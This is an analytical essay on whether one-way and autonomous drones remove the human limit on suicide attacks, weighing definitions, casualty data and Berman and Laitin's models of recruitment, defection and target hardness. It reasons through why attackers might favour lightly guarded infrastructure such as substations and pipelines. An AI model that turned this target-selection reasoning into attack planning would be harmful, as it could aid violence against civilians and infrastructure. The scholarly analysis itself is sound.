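# Autonomous drones and the human limits on suicide attacks against infrastructure

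## Suicide attacks, one-way drones and infrastructure: the basic terms

A suicide attack is an attack whose success depends on the attacker's death. The tactic took its modern form in Lebanon in the early 1980s. By mid-2005, 32 groups had used it in 28 countries, according to Ami Pedahzur and Arie Perliger's introduction to *Root Causes of Suicide Terrorism* (2006). Suicide attacks have become much rarer since the mid-2010s. Over roughly the same period, armed drones, which are aircraft with no one aboard, have spread from a few militaries to many states and non-state armed groups. Many are one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike the target.

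Some analysts connect suicide attacks and one-way drones through the "human bottleneck", the claim that the need for people willing to die limited how many suicide attacks took place and what they hit. An organisation that wanted to guide a bomb all the way to its target once needed such a person, whose motives affected where and whom they would strike. If the claim is right, drones should make attacks on lightly guarded infrastructure more common, and drones that need no pilot should have the largest effect. Testing the claim requires clear definitions, because researchers disagree about what counts as a suicide attack or a soft target, and "autonomous" covers several different kinds of machine.

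### What counts as a suicide attack

Boaz Ganor, an Israeli scholar of terrorism, gives a strict definition in *The Rationality of the Islamic Radical Suicide attack phenomenon*, published by ICT, the counter-terrorism institute he directed. In a suicide attack, the act itself is "dependent upon the death of the perpetrator". The attacker either presses the button and dies, or refrains and nothing happens. He cannot carry out part of the mission and hope to live. An attack that could have succeeded with the attacker alive does not meet this definition, even if he wrote a will or expected to be shot.

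A gunman who expects to die but might escape is hard to classify. In February 1994 Baruch Goldstein shot dead 29 Muslims praying at a holy site in Hebron and kept firing until people there overpowered and killed him. He had no escape plan and had left his family a note saying he did not expect to return. Ganor does not count this as a suicide attack because the killing did not require Goldstein's death. Ganor compares such gunmen to soldiers fighting against heavy odds, who know that death is near but can still hope to survive.

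In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, the American political scientist Robert Pape (2003) describes the suicide terrorist as someone who "does not expect to survive a mission", which fits Goldstein. But in a footnote, Pape distinguishes a narrow definition, in which attackers kill themselves, from a broad one that includes anyone who fully expects others to kill them. He gives Goldstein as an example of the broad kind and includes only the narrow kind in his data. He says most of the literature does the same, and that clear cases like Goldstein's are so few that adding them would not change the findings.

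The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari's early definition of suicide terrorism was a "readiness to die in the process of committing a terrorist act", which would include Goldstein. Ganor objects to this wording because many attackers are ready to die in attacks that don't require their deaths. By a 2004 conference, summarised in the National Institute of Justice's *Suicide Terrorism* (2006), Merari had narrowed the term to intentionally killing oneself in order to kill others for a political or ideological goal. This excluded high-risk missions and couriers who did not know what they carried. Sheehan's (2014) review of research on whether suicide terrorists are suicidal still gives the older wording as Merari's definition.

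The three define the phenomenon differently but count nearly the same events. This is because no one can ask a dead gunman what he expected, and Merari argued that guessing would contaminate the data. Even the narrow count leaves some cases unclear, as Assaf Moghadam shows in a chapter of Pedahzur's collection. Reports from Iraq describe drivers who did not know that their vehicles would explode, and Pape counts the four hijacked aircraft of 11 September 2001 as one attack, where Moghadam would count four.

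The gunmen matter to the argument about drones because an organisation that sends people on a mission they will almost certainly not survive needs recruits about as committed as suicide bombers. The narrow count leaves the gunmen out, so it probably understates how many people willing to die armed groups were able to find.

### Why organisations valued the tactic

Analysts have long compared suicide attackers to machines. Martin (2023) writes that they "act like guided missiles", and counter-terrorism specialists cited by The Washington Times (2006) called the bomber the ultimate "smart bomb", able to adjust until the last second. Ganor's paper explains the comparison by describing other ways to set off a bomb. A bomb on a timer can go off when nobody is near. A remotely triggered bomb solves the timing problem but has to stay where the attacker left it. A person can carry the bomb, wait,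 turn back or choose another place.

Ganor lists other advantages. The organisation need not plan an escape, often the hardest part of an operation, and police cannot question a dead attacker. The attacker's willingness to die also draws press coverage and persuades some onlookers that a real grievance lies behind the act. Unlike the others, this last advantage depends on a human attacker. A machine might replace a person in steering a bomb, but its destruction is not a sacrifice, so an organisation that values the sacrifice as a message would lose that message.

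Ganor also holds that success is "virtually guaranteed" once the attacker has set off. Moghadam cites an Israeli security expert who estimated that around 2 percent of suicide bombers in Israel succeeded in their plans. Both can be true if most plots fail before the attacker leaves, which is when Ganor urges security services to act. If so, the organisation's difficulty was largely in getting a willing person to the point of setting off.

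The best-known figures on deaths from suicide attacks come from the sociologist Riaz Hassan, in RealClearWorld's *What Motivates Suicide Bombers?* (2009). Hassan writes that 1,200 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2006 made up 4 percent of all terrorist attacks and killed 14,599 people, 32 percent of all deaths from terrorism. That is about twelve deaths per suicide attack, and the percentages imply about one death per attack of any other kind. Later authors often repeat these figures. *Divergent paths to martyrdom and significance among suicide attackers* (Webber, Klein and colleagues, 2015) takes them from a later book of Hassan's, so it does not provide a second estimate.

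Other data give a lower share of deaths. In *When Suicide Kills*, Alakoc (2017) used the Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of attacks, and found that suicide attacks made up 3 percent of all attacks from 1970 to 2015 and caused about 14 percent of the deaths. From 2010 to 2015 they caused 19 percent. Part of the gap comes from the starting date, since the 1970s add many ordinary attacks and hardly any suicide attacks. The State Department's figures for 2005, as The Washington Times reported them, fall in between, at 3 percent of incidents and more than 20 percent of deaths. Across these sources, suicide attacks account for a few percent of attacks and roughly a seventh to a third of deaths.

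Human guidance does not explain the whole difference. Organisations often sent suicide attackers to crowded places, where an attack kills more people however it is delivered. Alakoc's own explanation rests on such choices of place and victim. Deaths are also a reasonable measure of an attack on people but a poor measure of an attack on a power line, which can black out a city without directly killing anyone.

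### Four degrees of control

One-way attack drones do not return, unlike armed drones that release a weapon and fly home. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most are loitering munitions, which can circle for long periods until an operator on the ground or sensors on the aircraft find a target. Others follow pre-programmed directions to a stationary target. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How one-way attack drones challenge security norms in Ukraine* (2023) cites a study by the researcher Dan Gettinger that found more than 180 designs in development or active use.

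For the human bottleneck, the useful way to sort them is by what a person decides, and when.

| Degree of control | Who chooses the target | What a person does after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot or a commander | Steers throughout the flight |
| Pre-programmed drone | A planner, before launch | Nothing |
| Piloted drone with automatic guidance at the end | The pilot, during the flight | Steers until software takes over for the last stretch |
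| Fully autonomous weapon | The weapon's software, after launch | Nothing |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse, because neither drone has a pilot in flight and news reports call both autonomous. The pre-programmed drone flies to a fixed location that a person picked, whether or not the intended target is still there. A fully autonomous weapon selects a target by itself. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* argues for this kind of distinction between a human operator's decision, an automated process and an autonomous system, because responsibility for a strike is hard to establish when the wording doesn't distinguish them.

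Each row describes a way of using a drone on a given flight, and a single model may be capable of more than one. That makes claims of autonomy hard to check from outside. After reports that a drone in Libya had attacked people without a human decision, Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* concluded that it was hard to say definitively whether a machine had made the choice.

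None of the four degrees requires an attacker to die. Even the simplest remotely piloted drone removes that limit, without any autonomy. The later degrees reduce the number of people involved during the attack and their chances to change their minds. A pilot can turn away from a target at the last moment. The planner of a pre-programmed flight can reconsider only until launch, and whoever launches a fully autonomous weapon may not know in advance exactly what it will strike.

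### The trouble with "kamikaze"

Journalists and soldiers often call one-way attack drones "kamikaze drones" or "suicide drones". "Kamikaze" is Japanese for "divine wind" and commonly refers to the pilots whom Japan ordered, in the Second World War, to crash aircraft loaded with explosives into targets such as American warships. Popular Science's *It’s time to stop using ‘kamikaze’ to describe the exploding drones* objects to the term because the drones have no pilot on board to die, although their strikes sometimes kill people.

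The usage spread partly because there was no better term. After the attack on Saudi oil facilities on 14 September 2019, commentators called the weapons drones, cruise missiles and a swarm. E-International Relations' *The “Drone” Lexicon* traces "kamikaze drone" to a phrase that some of these commentators took from local participants in the conflict. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* suggests "one way attack" drone as a better label.

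Calling a drone a kamikaze raises a question of taste, but it also assumes from the outset that the machine is a straightforward replacement for the person, which is the point in dispute. Webber and colleagues recount that the Japanese pilots had little wish to die and volunteered because refusing would have dishonoured them and their families. The human bottleneck concerns this kind of pressure and the possibility of resisting it, and neither applies to a drone.

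### Soft targets, hard targets and critical infrastructure

A soft target is a place with little protection, and a hard target is one that is guarded or otherwise difficult to attack. Critical infrastructure means the facilities a society depends on, such as power, fuel, water, transport and communications, and it can be either soft or hard. A nuclear power station has fences and armed guards, while an electricity substation at the edge of a town may be unstaffed and protected only by a fence.

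Authors disagree about what makes a target "soft". Many add a second condition, that civilians gather at the place. Alakoc's examples are busy malls, restaurants and concert arenas. Haugstvedt's *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024) reports a common definition that combines the two conditions, in which soft targets are difficult to protect and likely to produce mass casualties. An unguarded substation meets only the first part of that definition.

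Haugstvedt, who records drone attacks by non-state armed groups, had to classify such cases one by one. Civilian airports usually lack the drone defences a military base might have, but they are more secure than an open market. Refineries and merchant ships probably lack these defences too, but they do not hold crowds of unprepared civilians. Haugstvedt therefore codes many such civilian sites as hard targets. Several would count as soft if judged only by their protection against drones, so a reader who does not know how the sites were coded could conclude that armed groups mostly avoid weakly defended places.

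How hard a target is also depends on the threat. Guards and gates that stop a person with a bomb may not stop an aircraft, so a refinery that is a hard target for a suicide attacker can be a soft one for a drone.

Older records of suicide attacks do not help much with infrastructure. Pedahzur and Perliger divided the civilian targets of these attacks into politicians, diplomats, tourists, and populated sites such as restaurants and public transport, and pipelines and substations fit none of these categories.

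## The argument that drones remove the human limit

The human bottleneck is one step in a longer argument about drones. Several writers have each supplied a part of it. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. Suicide attacks were effective because a person guided the weapon to its target. (A claim of fact.)
2. Two things limited these attacks: the supply of people willing to die, and what those people wanted to strike. (The supply is a matter of fact, the wishes a matter of motive.)
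3. A drone guides a weapon to its target with neither limit. (Mostly fact, with a claim about motives inside it.)
4. Autonomy removes the pilot as well. (Fact.)
5. Much critical infrastructure is lightly guarded. (Fact.)

The conclusion is that attacks on infrastructure should rise.

The motives in premise 3 are those of the pilot, who may refuse to fly a drone into a hospital. Premise 4 is meant to remove those motives too, but someone still has to decide to launch the drone.

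There is also a gap between premise 5 and the conclusion. A lightly guarded pumping station is an opportunity, but people often pass up opportunities. For attacks on infrastructure to rise, the remaining leaders and planners must want to strike it, and must have held back because their recruits were too few or unwilling. If they would rather hit soldiers or crowds, drones should bring more attacks on those targets. The argument's proponents do little to defend this missing premise about motives, and most of them were thinking of attacks on people.

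### Where the premises came from

P. W. Singer (2009) made the point about volunteers early, in the TED talk *Military robots and the future of war*. He predicted that robots would strengthen individuals against governments and widen terrorism. According to the transcript on Digitalcast, he remarked that nobody has to promise a robot a reward in the afterlife before it will blow itself up. He expected a cross between "al Qaeda 2.0" and a new Unabomber. The original Unabomber was an American who acted alone and posted bombs to his victims for seventeen years. A robot would change more for someone like him, who had no recruits and no plan to die himself, than for al-Qaeda, which had recruits who were willing to die.

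Paul Rogers, a professor of peace studies at Bradford University, compares suicide bombers and drones as weapons in *Suicide-bombs without the suicides*, which openDemocracy first published in September 2012. He starts with the cruise missiles of the 1980s, which flew to coordinates that nobody could change after launch. A suicide bomber can change the plan on the way, as Ganor also observed. Rogers argues that armed drones gave states the same ability, because an operator thousands of miles away watches the target and decides in real time. He writes that a suicide bomber and a drone do not differ at all in this respect.

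Rogers had in mind the American Reaper, which fires missiles and flies home, so it is not a one-way attack drone. He admits that its likeness to a suicide bomber is imperfect. Nobody can divert the missile in its last seconds, the intelligence behind a strike may be wrong, and the drone may not quite match a bomber's precision. His article supports premise 1 and the part of premise 3 about guidance.

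Rogers offers no support for premise 2. He describes the typical bomber as a volunteer who is "dedicated, intelligent and knowledgeable" about the objective, and he treats that commitment as a strength of the tactic. He never suggests that such people were scarce, and he notes that suicide bombing had become much more frequent. One of his examples also seems to count against the claim that volunteers would not die for an economic target. In January 1996 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, sent a suicide bomber in a truck to the central bank in Colombo. But the explosion killed almost 100 people, so it was an attack on a crowd as well as on a bank.

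Rogers did forecast that non-state armed groups would have armed drones within a few years, perhaps within months, but his reasons differed from those of the later argument. He thought that Western drone strikes would provoke retaliation, that sympathetic governments might help, and that skilled engineers within these movements could adapt civilian technology. He also expected such groups to attack the bases from which Western pilots flew drones, or soft targets nearby, with or without drones.

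Scott Romaniuk and Tobias Burgers moved the comparison from state drones to those of armed groups in *Entering the Era of ‘Unmanned Terrorism’* (2017). They call suicide attacks the "weapon of choice" of terrorist organisations over four decades and suggest that this may be about to change. They rely on records from the Chicago Project on Security and Terrorism, a research group that counts suicide attacks, which show more than 100 groups trying the tactic and adapting it. Groups moved between belts, cars and other delivery methods as conditions changed, and Romaniuk and Burgers expect drones to be the next step. Their main example is an attack on 2 October 2016, in which an Islamic State drone carrying a bomb killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French paratroopers. On this basis they forecast more drone attacks by militant groups over the following decade.

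Their evidence shows that armed groups experiment, but not that the groups were looking for a way to stop using volunteers. The changes in the Chicago data are in how suicide attackers carried their bombs. In another of their examples, the Taliban used a drone in late 2016 to film a suicide car bombing, which a volunteer still carried out.

*The Next Generation of Terror*, by the same two writers in The National Interest, comes closer to an argument about supply. It points out that the people behind a drone attack can strike again. Ten suicide attacks require ten attackers, while one pilot could in principle fly ten drone attacks and get better with practice. This holds for any remotely piloted drone, and it would matter most to a group with few committed members.

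### What autonomy was supposed to change

Premise 4 took shape in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations that followed a 2017 workshop at Oxford. The researchers reason from labour costs. If software can do work that once took human effort and skill, more people can afford to carry out a given kind of attack, and those who already could will be able to do it more often. Lower costs may also make it worth striking targets that were not worth the cost before, which bears directly on infrastructure.

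This is probably the best available reason for linking drones to attacks on power lines and pipelines. An organisation with a few people prepared to die has reason to save them for targets that matter greatly to it, and a local blackout may not qualify. If it loses only a machine in an attack, lesser targets become worth considering. However, Brundage and colleagues make this argument about AI in general and do not apply it to the grid.

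They also argue that people who can attack anonymously and from far away may feel less empathy for their victims and expect less distress afterwards, and so be readier to attack. As evidence they cite military drone operators, who must still watch their targets and often develop post-traumatic stress. Geographical Imaginations' *Bodies and bombs*, a commentary on Rogers's article, similarly reports that remote pilots insist they are eighteen inches from the target, the distance from eye to screen, and that after a strike they must stay and record what it did to the bodies. If watching harms the pilots, a weapon that needs nobody to watch might remove that harm. But the claim about readiness to attack is only an inference from the harm that watching does, and nobody has shown that removing this harm leads people to attack who would otherwise refrain.

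The 2018 report gives much less support to premise 5. Brundage and colleagues describe safety-critical facilities and infrastructure, such as airports, as "hard targets" whose owners can afford defences against drones, and places full of people as "soft targets". On this view, drones put crowds at greater risk than infrastructure. But the owners of thousands of small sites, such as rural substations, cannot defend each one as an airport operator might. Premise 5 is plausible for small and scattered facilities but doubtful for large ones.

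Jacob Ware, then a recent graduate in security studies, combined these points into a fuller argument in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (2019). He gives three reasons why terrorist groups would want fully autonomous weapons: they would be cheap, hard to trace and effective. As part of the first reason, he argues that groups would need fewer people, since one person could do more damage alone. On effectiveness, he quotes Singer, who wrote in 2012 that attackers would no longer have to be suicidal to do what "previously might have required" it, which "allows new players into the game".

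Ware's examples are much simpler than the weapons he warns about. He writes that completely autonomous weapons had not yet reached the battlefield, and one of his main cases, the January 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria, involved 13 drones pre-programmed to fly to a chosen place. He also writes that terrorist groups have rarely used chemical and biological weapons, cluster munitions or barrel bombs, although all of these have been within their reach, and he thinks this is partly because of the stigma. Groups might avoid autonomous drones for similar reasons, even if the drones were available and useful.

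Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google China, states the human bottleneck most plainly. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, Lee (2021) asks what would happen if attackers could remove suicide bombers "from the equation altogether". He writes that dying for a cause is "a high hurdle for anyone" and that autonomous weapons would remove that hurdle for killers. The article, adapted from his book *AI 2041*, first appeared in The Atlantic on the twentieth anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

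Lee credits autonomy with something that remotely piloted drones already do. His sentence about the hurdle also describes people in general, but an armed group needs perhaps a few dozen recruits. A hurdle that stops almost everyone can still leave enough volunteers for an organisation that can find the exceptions. Lee offers no evidence from the record of recruitment on whether it did.

### Output follows the scarcest input

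A bottleneck is whichever necessary thing runs out first. A bakery whose oven can bake only two hundred loaves a day can't bake more by buying more flour. The things needed for suicide attacks include willing people, materials, money, planners and secrecy. To claim that volunteers were the bottleneck is to claim that they ran out before the rest.

This example uses three imaginary attackers and invented numbers. It assumes that every attack uses one set of materials and either one volunteer or one drone.

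| Attacker | Volunteers | Sets of materials | Drones | Attacks possible without drones | Attacks possible with drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisation | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Small cell | 4 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Lone actor unwilling to die | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The large organisation gains nothing from drones that replace volunteers, because it has forty volunteers and can equip only five of them. The small cell gains a great deal because it was short of people. The lone actor can carry out one attack instead of none, which is the case Singer had in mind when he wrote of new players.

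The same example can separate the two halves of premise 2. Suppose that only one of the large organisation's forty volunteers would die to black out a city, and the others would die only to kill enemy soldiers. Without drones, at most one of its five attacks can target the power grid, whereas with drones all five can. The number of attacks stays the same, but the targets may change. The claim about volunteers' wishes could therefore be right even if volunteers were plentiful, and a count of attacks would not show it. Testing the claim would require comparing the group's targets before and after it had drones, and knowing that its leaders wanted to hit the grid in the first place.

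Real organisations are less simple than this, because money can buy materials, publicity can bring in recruits, and a drone is itself an input that somebody has to obtain. Writing about defence, Brundage and colleagues note that an attacker needs both a drone and something dangerous for it to carry. Many developed countries control access to explosives reasonably well, and their security services uncover many plots while the plotters are trying to get materials. Where access to materials is what limits attacks, drones do not remove that limit.

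Trust may also have been scarce. In *Hard Targets*, the economist Eli Berman and the political scientist David Laitin argue that a suicide attack endangers the whole organisation if any operative, including the attacker, defects by betraying the operation. On their account, groups that demand large sacrifices from members are well suited to such attacks, because the demands deter people who want the benefits of membership without doing their share. An organisation that has forty volunteers but trusts only five is in much the same position as one with materials for five attacks. Drones could help it by taking the attacker out of the plot, but the people who buy, store and launch the drones can defect too.

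### Lightly guarded places did not need a volunteer

Premises 2 and 5 are hard to reconcile. Berman and Laitin predict that organisations will choose suicide attacks when the target is well protected and the damage is great. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* tests a theory with the same logic on attacks from 1970 to 2016. A suicide attack does more damage and needs no escape route, so it should be most useful against places that are difficult to enter and leave. An unguarded substation is easy to enter and leave, so an attacker could already damage one and walk away. If armed groups have left such places alone, a shortage of people willing to die is a poor explanation.

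A defender of the argument can answer that "lightly guarded" should mean lightly guarded against drones, as a fenced and patrolled refinery may be. Someone attacking such a site on foot might well have died, and a drone removes that risk. This repairs the argument but limits it to sites with good protection on the ground and poor protection overhead. It no longer covers unguarded sites, which seem at first to be the most worrying.

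A defender of the argument can also define the human limit as unwillingness to risk capture rather than unwillingness to die. Many people who would never die for a cause would also not risk years in prison for it, and someone who attacks a substation in person may be seen or caught. Ware's point about traceability and the remarks of Brundage and colleagues on anonymity apply here. This may be the more realistic worry for countries at peace. But this version of the argument is no longer about suicide attacks, and evidence about who volunteered to die cannot confirm it. The relevant comparison would be with arsonists and saboteurs who meant to get away.

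### A weak version and a strong version

The weak version of the argument is that drones add an option. Groups that already carry out attacks will sometimes use a drone instead of a car bomb, a mortar or a volunteer, and some people who had no workable option will now have one. RAND, an American research institute, studied the question in 2008. According to DefenceTalk's summary, its analysts took the position of an attacker and compared drones and cruise missiles with vest bombs, car bombs and mortars for several kinds of attack. They reasoned that a new weapon must be judged against the alternatives attackers always have. RAND's *Evaluating novel threats to the homeland* concluded that drones and cruise missiles were a "niche threat", and looked for defences that would also work against other kinds of attack.

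Small drones have become far cheaper and more capable since then, so the word "niche" no longer fits, but the method is still sound. A drone attack that replaces a car bombing doesn't add to the total number of attacks, so drone attacks can become more common while the total stays flat or falls. The attack of October 2016 showed that the option existed, so the weak version of the argument is hardly in dispute.

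In the strong version of the argument, drones remove the limit. Attacks increase until something else runs short, and they spread to targets that volunteers would not have died for. In the invented figures, the small cell would go from four attacks to fifteen, the number it has materials for, because drones would be so easy to get that it never ran short of them. Lee comes closest to this view. Singer is more careful, writing only that some attacks "might" once have required a suicidal attacker. The strong version makes testable predictions. A group with plenty of drones should have little reason to keep sending people to die, unless it values the sacrifice itself, and its choice of targets should change once it no longer depends on what volunteers are willing to die for.

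Both versions are often confused with a third claim, that small autonomous drones are weapons of mass destruction. Ware quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who imagines a million killer drones released from the back of one truck, and Lee writes that a swarm of 10,000 could in theory wipe out half a city for as little as $10 million. Whether small weapons could do this is disputed. The claim concerns how many people a single attack could kill, while the human bottleneck concerns how many attacks take place and what they hit. Either could be true without the other. A swarm of 10,000 drones needs no volunteers or pilots, but somebody has to buy, store and hide 10,000 armed aircraft, so the scarcest input matters again, which favours governments over small cells.

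The mass-destruction claim is also about killing people, not damaging infrastructure. The weapon Tegmark describes would kill a chosen category of people, "leaving everybody and everything else unscathed", including the power supply.

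## Whether willing attackers were the scarce resource

Berman and Laitin (2008) found in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* that rebels used suicide attacks more than once in only five of the 69 countries that had civil wars in the second half of the twentieth century. This rarity may not be due to a lack of volunteers, as the human bottleneck would imply. In their earlier paper on hard targets, Berman and Laitin wrote that recruiting suicide attackers is "easier than many surmise". They argue that the real difficulty was finding accomplices who would not defect, whether by informing on the others, surrendering or backing out.

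If they are right, the first half of premise 2 is wrong, at least for the organisations that used the tactic most.

### When a suicide attack is worth the loss

Berman and Laitin model how operatives, the people who plan and supply an attack and expect to survive it, choose between two kinds of attack.

In an ordinary attack, the attacker hopes to escape. There is some chance, p, that guards or police catch him, and p rises as the target gets harder. The model assumes that a captured attacker talks, so the attack fails and the authorities capture or kill the operatives too. In a suicide attack nobody is left to question, and p no longer matters. But the group is certain to lose a committed member, and it has to compensate a bereaved family. Call that cost Z, and call the value of a successful attack to the operatives V. In simplified form, the two options are worth:

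- ordinary attack: (1 − p) × V
- suicide attack: V − Z

The suicide attack is better when p × V is greater than Z, which requires a target that is both well guarded and valuable. The table shows this with invented numbers and Z set at 4. The last column, which is not part of Berman and Laitin's model, assumes that no member of the group dies in a drone attack, that the drone hits as reliably as a person would, and that police have a 10 percent chance of catching the people behind it.

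| Target | Chance of capture in an ordinary attack | Value of success | Ordinary attack | Suicide attack | Drone attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly guarded, valuable | 10% | 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Well guarded, valuable | 60% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Well guarded, minor | 60% | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |

A group in this example sends a suicide attacker only to the well-guarded, valuable target. This fits what Berman and Laitin observed in Iraq, where insurgents mostly sent suicide attackers against foreign troops and well-defended Iraqi targets. Oil pipelines, which are very hard to protect, "do not merit suicide attacks".

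The drone adds nothing at the lightly guarded target and gives its largest proportional gain at the well-guarded but minor one. So drones could make lesser targets worthwhile even for a group with volunteers to spare, which is a better reason to worry about infrastructure than a shortage of volunteers is. This argument assumes that the drone is about as reliable as a person.

### Why betrayal limits the size of an attack

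Operatives can also sell the plot to the authorities, and the risk of that grows with their number. If each person has a 95 percent chance of staying loyal, the chance that nobody betrays the plot is about 60 percent with ten people and about 77 percent with five.

In the model, the temptation to inform also grows with the damage, because a government would pay more to prevent a worse attack. A defector can keep the whole reward, while loyal operatives divide a much smaller one. Above a certain level of damage, at least one member of the plot would gain more by informing, so the group has reason not to try. This makes suicide attacks difficult to organise, since they make sense only when the damage is large, which is also when the reward for betrayal is highest.

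The model assumes that the operatives already have a willing attacker, so it does not show that volunteers were plentiful. Berman and Laitin defend the assumption by pointing out that belief in an afterlife is common, that some people will die to help their community, and that a tiny fraction of a population is enough. They also rely on Merari's interviews with failed bombers, who were psychologically healthy. They then reason by elimination that if willing people exist and few organisations manage to use them, something else must be scarce. In the journal version of the paper, they say more bluntly that the danger of defection is the "fundamental barrier". But they mostly pass over the possibility that an organisation has volunteers and decides not to use them.

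### How demanding groups screen out defectors

Berman and Laitin borrow their account of loyalty from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who wanted to explain why strict religious sects demand so much of their members. These sects often provide schooling, health care and help in hard times where the state does not. Their demands keep out free riders because some people have to give up more than others to meet them. Years in a seminary that teaches nothing an employer would pay for are a much bigger sacrifice for an ambitious person with good prospects than for someone with few, so the ambitious person tends not to join.

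The same filter is useful to an armed group. Members with poor prospects elsewhere gain less by leaving, and a defector loses the schools and clinics his family depends on. Berman and Laitin illustrate this with the Taliban, who had recruited heavily among students from religious schools. In 1994 the Taliban secured a trade route in southern Afghanistan that experienced warlords had only robbed. The guards at any checkpoint could steal a convoy's cargo, so merchants would set out only if they could trust every guard. This is only one case, however, and Pakistan's intelligence service was backing the Taliban.

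The statistical evidence comes mostly from Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia one, both ran large welfare networks. Berman and Laitin found that their suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003 killed an average of 11.4 people each, compared with 3.3 for five organisations without such networks. The 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut killed 241 servicemen and accounts for about a third of Hezbollah's total. The comparison between Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad is more useful, because the two had similar beliefs and fought the same enemy. Hamas killed 7.2 people per suicide attack, while Islamic Jihad, which provided few if any services, killed 4.0.

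A second comparison fits the theory less well. From 1980 to 2002, suicide attacks made up 35 percent of Hamas's recorded attacks and the same share of Islamic Jihad's. If suicide attacks depended on welfare networks, Islamic Jihad's share should have been far lower. Berman and Laitin concede that indoctrination may have played a part, or that Islamic Jihad, which had no political ambitions, may have lost less when a member died. Either way, a small organisation without a welfare network found people willing to die.

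The prediction about hard targets has stronger support. Between September 2000 and July 2003 the Israeli army recorded 17,405 attacks on Israelis in the West Bank and Gaza, a count that includes stone-throwing. These attacks killed 341 people, eight of them in suicide attacks. Inside the Green Line, the boundary between Israel and those territories, 730 attacks killed 511 people, 401 of them in suicide attacks. In the West Bank an attacker could shoot at a passing car and disappear among his neighbours. Inside Israel he had to get through checkpoints, avoid notice and then get home.

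It is impossible to separate the difficulty of a target from its value in these figures, because Israeli cities also had the crowded buses and restaurants where a bomber could kill the most people. In a doctoral dissertation, Goldenberg found that groups carry out more suicide attacks when a state increases its military personnel, as Berman and Laitin would expect, but that a larger share of those attacks hit soft targets. Berman and Laitin also reported that almost nine in ten suicide attacks struck people of a different religion from the attacker's, and reasoned that guards can pick out such attackers more easily. Their records stop in 2003. After that, according to Moghadam in *Motives for Martyrdom*, Iraq had more suicide bombings than all other countries had in the previous 25 years, and suicide attackers increasingly targeted Muslims.

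If defection was the real limit, the effect of drones depends on how many people have to know about the plot. A large organisation that replaces the attacker and his escort with suppliers, a launch crew and perhaps a pilot might not reduce that number. A cell in which two people do everything would be much safer from betrayal, and a lone actor has no accomplices at all. In one respect a drone is worse for the group than a volunteer, because a pilot survives the attack and police can question him if they catch him.

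### Skill was scarcer than willingness

Some volunteers were also more effective than others. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) used Israeli security service reports on 148 Palestinian bombers who set out between September 2000 and August 2005. Of these, 18 percent had gone beyond high school, compared with 8 percent of Palestinians generally. The gap may partly reflect age, since the bombers were mostly young adults and the general figure covers all ages.

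Of the 148 attackers, 42 (28 percent) failed. Some could not detonate the bomb, some panicked and detonated it too early, and some backed out. Civilians, police or soldiers stopped others. Ganor's claim that success is "virtually guaranteed" once the attacker is on the way is therefore too strong. Those who failed were 18.8 years old on average, compared with 22.0 for the rest. Seven percent of those who failed had gone beyond high school, compared with 23 percent of the rest.

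Organisations appear to have understood this. They tended to send older bombers to cities of more than 50,000 people, where an attack could kill more. In those cities, bombers with higher education killed roughly four to six more people than bombers without it, even when the study accounted for the target's importance and its distance from the bomber's home. Benmelech and Berrebi cannot rule out another explanation, that organisations trusted older recruits more and gave them missions with a lower risk of capture.

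An earlier study by Berrebi found that 55 percent of the bombers whose education he could trace had some higher education, three times the share in his later study with Benmelech. Benmelech and Berrebi suspect that the older data left out bombers who failed. They also suggest that organisations wanted more bombers than they could find during the uprising that began in 2000, and so became less selective. There were 60 suicide attacks in 2002, almost twice as many as in the year before or the year after. The youngest bomber in the data was 12. If the second explanation is right, willing people did run short, but this led to worse bombers rather than fewer attacks.

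With drones, skilled people would survive their attacks and could train others. Organisations would then be short of people who can keep drones working rather than competent volunteers, and the severity of that shortage would depend on how much the drones fly themselves. An organisation with many young volunteers but no engineers might do worse with drones than with suicide bombers.

### Which organisations could adopt the tactic

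The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), treats suicide bombing as a military innovation and asks why most groups never took it up. He attributes this to organisational obstacles rather than money, since an often-quoted estimate puts the cost of a bomb at about $150. Groups that had trained their members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation now had to recruit and prepare people for whom neither mattered. Members whose standing rested on older methods had reason to resist the change. Horowitz counts the need for people willing to kill themselves as "a supply issue", but only as one of several difficulties for the organisation.

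He tested this on terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, using a group's age as a sign of how resistant it was to change. Young groups were more likely to adopt suicide attacks, and among religious groups the likelihood fell sharply with age. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque separatists of ETA were all leading groups before 1980, but none took up the tactic in the years after it appeared. Of the three, only the PLO ever did, through its Fatah faction and almost two decades late, according to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008).

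Groups also learned from one another. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent operatives to study with Hezbollah, despite the two groups' religious differences. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it lacked knowledge of how to organise the attack.

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli dispute this explanation. They reworked Horowitz's analysis to correct what they saw as problems in its design, and found that suicide terrorism no longer supported his theory. In their view, groups adopted the tactic because they faced technologically superior enemies, which is close to Berman and Laitin's point about hard targets. In a later exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, they argued that an organisation's age is a poor measure of its flexibility and that its size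 would be a better one.

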